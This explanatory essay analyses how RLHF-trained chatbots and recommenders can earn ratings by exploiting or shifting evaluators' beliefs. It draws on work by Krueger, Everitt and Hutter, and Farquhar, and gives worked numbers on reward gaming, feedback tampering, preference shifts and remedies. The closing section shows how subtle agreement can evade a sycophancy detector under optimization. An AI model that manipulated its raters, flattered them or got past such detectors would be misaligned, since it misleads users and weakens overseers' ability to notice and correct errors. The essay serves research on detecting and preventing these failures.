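OpenAI was able to withdraw its GPT-4o update because the sycophancy was visible. How likely a developer is to correct a system depends partly on how the system earns its ratings. If it exploits what evaluators already believe, it leaves their beliefs unchanged, and they might judge better next time. But a system that changes their beliefs takes away part of the developer's means of noticing the problem. Training rewards exploiting beliefs and changing them under different conditions.

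### When changing people pays

Suppose a system talks to the same evaluator many times. If it matches her views, she rates every conversation 7 out of 10. If it tries to shift her towards views that are easier to satisfy, she dislikes the first conversation and rates it 4, but rates every later one 9. Which strategy scores higher depends on the horizon, the number of ratings the training process counts when it scores the system's first move.

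| Rounds counted | Total from matching | Total from shifting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 |
| 3 | 21 | 22 |
| 10 | 70 | 85 |

A learner will match the evaluator's views if it counts points from one or two rounds, and shift them if it counts three or more. In general, if shifting earns c points less than matching in the first round and g points more in each later round, it gives the higher total once there are more than c/g later rounds. Here c is 3 and g is 2, so two later rounds are enough.

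Evaluators have some protection against this strategy when persuasion effects are small or fade quickly. If the shift raised her later ratings only from 7 to 7.5, shifting would need more than six later rounds to earn more than matching. If her views returned to normal after a single round at 9, shifting would earn 13 points and matching would earn 14. But persuasion effects can take weeks or months to fade. In the large British experiments, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and a daily user has about thirty conversations in that time.

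A learner can strengthen an evaluator's existing belief without giving up reward at first. Two flattering replies might both score 7 today, but one might also make the evaluator surer of her views and more generous tomorrow. A learner with a long horizon will prefer that reply, and a learner that counts only the current round has no reason to avoid it.

Standard RLHF has a short horizon. The reward model scores one reply, given the conversation so far, and the score doesn't depend on how the evaluator will judge other replies next month. This favours matching evaluators' existing beliefs over changing them, but a short horizon is a less reliable safeguard than it looks. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learning algorithms that can improve their scores by changing the data or the people they will meet later. They call the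 incentive to do this hidden if the learner doesn't act on it. They found that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the reward stays the same.

In one test, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. The researchers set the program to count only the current round, so it should defect every time. Ordinary training almost always produced that result. They then added an outer loop, which trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Programs trained this way often cooperated. Copies that happened to cooperate earned more over time, so the outer loop kept them, even though they had not learned to plan ahead.

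Even without an outer loop, a common algorithm called Q-learning kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A program that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so the algorithm wrongly credited the current move with a reward that the previous move had produced.

A developer who tries several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the most returning users runs a similar outer loop. Each version may have learned from ratings of single replies, but the developer chooses among them based on weeks or months of use.

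### Whether recommender systems make people predictable

The best-known form of this worry concerns recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and streaming services. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm built to maximize clicks will both find items people like to click on and change people so that their clicks are easier to predict. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so such an algorithm may push its users towards extremes.

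Krueger and colleagues simulated this with a toy news site whose users grow more interested in any topic they see and return more often if they like what they get. Adding the outer loop made the recommendations accurate sooner but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among systems with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly capable before it finds this strategy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) likewise argues that optimizing over long periods gives a recommender a direct incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy.

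These studies show that an incentive exists, but not how strongly it affects real recommenders. Krueger and colleagues state that they built their simulation so that exposure increases interest.

Two field studies from 2026 trace gains in engagement to better matching instead. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment at Netflix, where about two months of improvements to the recommendation algorithm led people to play something on 0.21% more days. The researchers attribute the increase to the new algorithm replacing poorly matched hits with less popular titles that suited viewers better.

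*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a temporary campaign, part of a content moderation effort, that left people more engaged with a platform after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute the lasting effect to the recommender, which learned from people's behaviour during the campaign. They argue that several patterns in the data make persuasion alone an unlikely explanation.

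Neither study refutes Russell, because people could watch more whether or not their tastes had changed, and tastes might change over years. The studies do show that a recommender can raise engagement by learning what people already like. This sacrifices less engagement than changing people's tastes if changing them lowers engagement at first.

People who notice that a platform is influencing them can also resist. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, show mathematically that users who cut back their consumption can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions while still getting some value from the platform. The users in this model know that what they consume affects them, but a person whose recommendations all fit their existing opinions may not notice any influence to react to.

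### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

Exploiting evaluators' beliefs and changing them are special cases of what AI safety researchers call reward gaming and reward tampering. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) consider systems that obtain reward without doing the intended task. Such a system games its reward if it exploits a mistake in the process that computes the reward, and tampers with the reward if it modifies that process. When evaluators are part of the process, matching their false beliefs is a form of gaming. Changing their beliefs to get better ratings is a form of tampering, which Everitt and Hutter call feedback tampering.

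They describe ongoing feedback as a promising remedy for gaming. Whenever a system finds a strategy that scores well but serves the user badly, the user can give that strategy a low score. They worry most that the system will prevent this feedback or manipulate the user who gives it.

However, the user can mark a strategy down only if they recognize that it serves them badly. Everitt and Hutter assume this recognition in their running example. An agent on a grid should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on tiles that change how much rocks and diamonds are worth. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent uses the tiles to make both worth one point and then collects both. Everitt and Hutter describe a design that gives the agent no reason to touch the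 tiles or avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

The example works because the user can tell a diamond from a rock. If she mistook quartz for diamond, the same agent would accept her correction, fill the goal area with quartz, and get her approval without tampering with anything. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that preventing tampering does not solve the problem of specifying a good reward.

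A system can also treat a person's feedback as evidence about what the person really wants, and could in principle allow for mistakes in that feedback. But it never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from its data alone how often people's ratings depart from that reward. The designer has to supply a model of those mistakes, and the system will treat any mistake the model leaves out as a preference.

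### Removing the incentive to change people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to train a system so that it gains nothing by changing people. The paper calls part of the world delicate if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The system gets no reward for gains that come from altering the delicate part, but keeps its reward for everything else.

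The designer estimates what the delicate part would have been like if the system had taken some default action, then calculates the reward as if that had happened. To make the estimate, the designer can simulate a policy they trust, use a rule for how people's views normally develop, or assume those views stay where they started.

One of their examples is an agent that earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent pushes the person in and collects 10 points. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates each reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will use the short route, since its objective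 doesn't require it to ignore what has already happened.

The same calculation applies to the horizon example. If the training process scores every round as if the evaluator still held her original views, a system that spends the first round trying to shift them can earn at most 4 + 7 + 7 = 18 over three rounds. Matching her views earns 21 and stays ahead over any longer horizon. But if an honest answer that contradicts her earns 5, matching still beats honesty by 2 points in every round. The path-specific objective removes the change term from the earlier formula but leaves the exploitation term as it was.

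Holding the user's beliefs fixed can even increase flattery's lead. In the business plan example, flattery led by only 0.9 points when the honest reply convinced the user that the budget had a hole in it. With those beliefs held fixed, it led by 1.5. The objective removes the reward for good arguments along with the reward for manipulation. A designer could treat only people's values as delicate and let factual beliefs change, but political views often combine the two.

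Farquhar and colleagues show that their approach includes an earlier proposal to learn a model of someone's preferences and then freeze it. A reward model that stays fixed throughout a training run has much the same effect. The system's answers cannot gradually change it, but the system can still learn to match whatever it contains, including any verdicts that raters reached because an answer misled them as they read it.

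Removing the incentive to change people doesn't guarantee that they will stay the same. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on Krueger's toy news site and found that they slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The drift continued because users still grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more by showing people the same topics repeatedly. Farquhar and colleagues also consider a user who happens to be most interested in content that would radicalize them. A system that only matched this user's interests would still change their views.

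"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls a state stable if side effects are unlikely to harm it, and suggests that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. Evidence that persuasion fades supports this suggestion and makes path-specific objectives more promising as a safeguard for people's attitudes, but it is not a reason to expect better ratings.

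### How far existing errors limit the damage

An optimist might reply that a system that can only match people's beliefs is a much smaller problem than one that changes them, because it can exploit only the errors that evaluators already make. If evaluators are wrong about 5 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a system that always repeats their opinion will be wrong about those 5 and no others, however strongly the developer optimizes it. The system also leaves those errors unchanged, so a developer who finds one can still correct it a year later with better information or better raters. A system that manipulates evaluators may give them new errors and make them worse at noticing the old ones.

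This is a good reason to fear manipulation more, and for yes-or-no questions the limit is real. Open questions give an optimizer many more chances. Suppose each possible wrong answer has a 1% chance of appealing to evaluators more than the right one. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a system can exploit the evaluators on 1% of such questions. A request for an explanation or a business plan has countless wrong answers. If training tries 300 of them, and the appeal of each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one beats the right answer is

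1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

In both cases, evaluators misjudge one wrong answer in a hundred. They would do very well if tested on randomly chosen wrong answers, but optimization concentrates the system's answers among the few they misjudge.

New ratings help when evaluators come to recognize an error, as when a compliment they enjoyed at first becomes tiresome by the twentieth reply. Otherwise, new ratings from the same people will repeat the error. Suppose each rater independently has a 55% chance of preferring a particular wrong answer. The majority will choose that answer about 63% of the time with 11 raters, 84% with 101, and 99.9% with 1,001. A larger sample reduces the random variation that sometimes produces a majority for the right answer.

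Partial correction can also make the remaining errors harder to find. If evaluators mark down open flattery but miss a one-sided choice of facts, retraining will reduce the flattery but may leave the one-sidedness. The campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* shows how an attempt to improve people's behaviour on a platform can also become data for its recommender, with effects the organizers didn't plan.

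Another weakness of the claim that errors stay fixed is that the population of users can change. Krueger and colleagues distinguish this from changes in what users want. For example, a news outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away, and a recommender's measured performance can improve as a result. Chatbot ratings could likewise change because different people are giving them.

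A chatbot might have 100 users, half of whom hold a misconception that the chatbot agrees with. If 5% of the users who hold it and 15% of those who don't leave each month, about 37 of the first group and 19 of the second remain after six months. Users with the misconception now make up 66% of the raters instead of 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. A developer who collects new ratings from the remaining users will find more support for the error than before. This is less of a problem with hired raters, because a company can decide who stays in the pool.

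### What each remedy can detect

Researchers have suggested several ways to reduce or reveal these errors. These methods test for different things, so a system can pass one test and fail another.

| Remedy | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Track the same people's attitudes over time | Changed or strengthened beliefs | Answers that fit a belief and leave it alone |
| Reverse the user's stated view and ask again | Answers that depend on that view | Errors the system repeats to everyone |
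| Use raters with opposed beliefs | Answers that please only one side | Errors that both sides share |
| Separate prompt writers from raters | Ratings that reflect the writer's own beliefs | Raters' kindness to the writer, and common misconceptions |
| Collect feedback after outcomes are known | Pleasing answers that turned out badly | Errors on questions with no clear outcome |
| Penalize agreement with false claims | Agreement that a detector recognizes | Implicit agreement and selective framing |

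Tracking attitudes is the natural defence against manipulation, but even perfect tracking would have found nothing wrong at the sales manager's company. Carroll and colleagues propose that designers estimate, before releasing a recommender, how it would shift people's preferences, judge whether those shifts would be undesirable, and possibly penalize them during training. The follow-up to the persuasion experiments, five to ten months later, shows that researchers can measure attitudes over long periods. To detect whether existing attitudes had strengthened, they would have to follow individuals instead of averages and include people who stopped using the system.

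Reversing the user's stated view can reveal exploitation that tracking misses. A developer could ask 100 factual questions twice, once as a user who believes a claim and once as a user who denies it. If the system agrees with both users on 30 of the questions, at least 30 of its answers must be wrong, and the developer can establish this without knowing which answers are right. The method doesn't suit questions about taste or personal circumstances, where a good answer depends on who is asking.

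Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested models with a matching profile of the user, and also with earlier conversations placed before the user's message. Unwarranted agreement rose even when the conversation came from a different invented user, so the increase doesn't depend only on a match with the person asking. A developer could also test a reward model by giving it the same answer after two opposing prompts and comparing the scores.

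A reward model can learn that agreement is good even when its training data include both sides of an issue. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters may prefer agreement with whichever view the prompt expresses. If supporters of a tax usually get higher-rated answers when the chatbot supports it, and opponents when the chatbot opposes it, the data look balanced even though agreement is rated higher on both sides.

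Raters with opposed beliefs can help with such cases if they judge the same answers, but the result depends on how the developer combines their ratings. Suppose supporters of the tax rate an answer in its favour 8 out of 10 and opponents rate it 5, and the ratings are reversed for an answer against it. Everyone rates a balanced answer 6. If the developer averages all the ratings and the two groups are the same size, each one-sided answer gets 6.5 and beats the balanced one. If the developer instead scores each answer by its lower group average, the one-sided answers get 5 and the balanced one wins with 6. However, a vague answer that offends nobody could also win under the second method.

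Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend representative groups of raters and sampling for diversity. They also suggest checking how a dataset combines valid and invalid claims, different subjects, and users' openness to disagreement, then reweighting it so that pressure to agree is not concentrated where users need correction. The differences they found between datasets make these suggestions plausible, but they did not retrain a model to test them.

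Having people other than the prompt writers rate responses is a narrower measure. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it helps, but they did not test this. It also loses information, because the person who asked for a recipe knows better than a stranger whether it suits their kitchen and tastes. A developer might therefore keep writers' ratings for questions of preference and use independent raters for questions of fact, although someone would first have to sort the questions into those two groups.

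#### Feedback after the outcome

Remedies that only rearrange raters still depend on at least one of them knowing better. Feedback collected after an outcome can add information that none of the raters had. The user with the business plan might rate the flattering reply 7.7 at first and 3 a year later, after running out of money. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of the news supports this approach in theory.

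Outcomes can mislead as well. The user who took antibiotics for a cold will probably recover within two weeks and may give the chatbot an even better rating, because they don't realize they would have recovered anyway. To learn whether the advice helped, a developer would need to compare similar people who received different advice. Many answers have no clear outcome, and others take years to prove right or wrong.

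Delayed ratings also lengthen a system's horizon. If its reward depends on how the user rates it a year from now, the system can gain by shifting the user's views or standards in the meantime, as in the example where shifting was advantageous from the third round onwards. Delayed ratings, used to remedy exploitation, would then restore the incentive for manipulation. Developers can reduce this risk by using a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program ran or a business stayed solvent, or by combining delayed ratings with a path-specific objective.

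#### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead of the raters. On prompts that express a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees:

corrected reward = r − λA

As before, A is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing on a given prompt is

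λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. Here m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers from the earlier analysis. Among all the ways to prevent an increase in agreement, Shapira and colleagues prove that this one stays closest to the model that ordinary training would have produced.

In the example where raters preferred agreement 55% of the time, the penalty is 0.20, which equals the reward gap. With this penalty, the share of answers agreeing with the error stays at 30% instead of rising to 96%. In the example where a few corrections were excellent, the penalty is 0.40 at an optimization strength of 0.5 and zero at a strength of 2, because stronger optimization already favours correction.

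The penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that agreed with an error 30% of the time before training will still do so afterwards. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single penalty for all prompts. This keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

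They did not test the penalty themselves, but they report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. They leave it to future work to test whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

The developer also needs to know which prompts express a false belief and which answers agree with it. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, training a small classifier, or reading the signal from the model's internal activity. But users often imply their views without stating them, and an answer can support a view through selective framing, so a detector may not reliably distinguish neutrality from mild endorsement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched experts' judgements on about 93% of 99 difficult held-out cases.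 That is a good result, but nobody had optimized those answers to get past the grader.

Even a small gap in detection can matter under strong optimization. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers agree with an error at first, and the detector catches the nine in ten of them that agree openly. Openly agreeing answers then make up 27% of the total, subtly agreeing ones 3%, and corrections 70%. The developer applies the penalty of 0.20, which cancels the advantage of open agreement but not that of subtle agreement. After training at a strength of 20, subtly agreeing answers are about 55 times as common relative to corrections as they were before. Agreement with the error rises from 30% to 73% of answers, while detected agreement falls from 27% to 10%.
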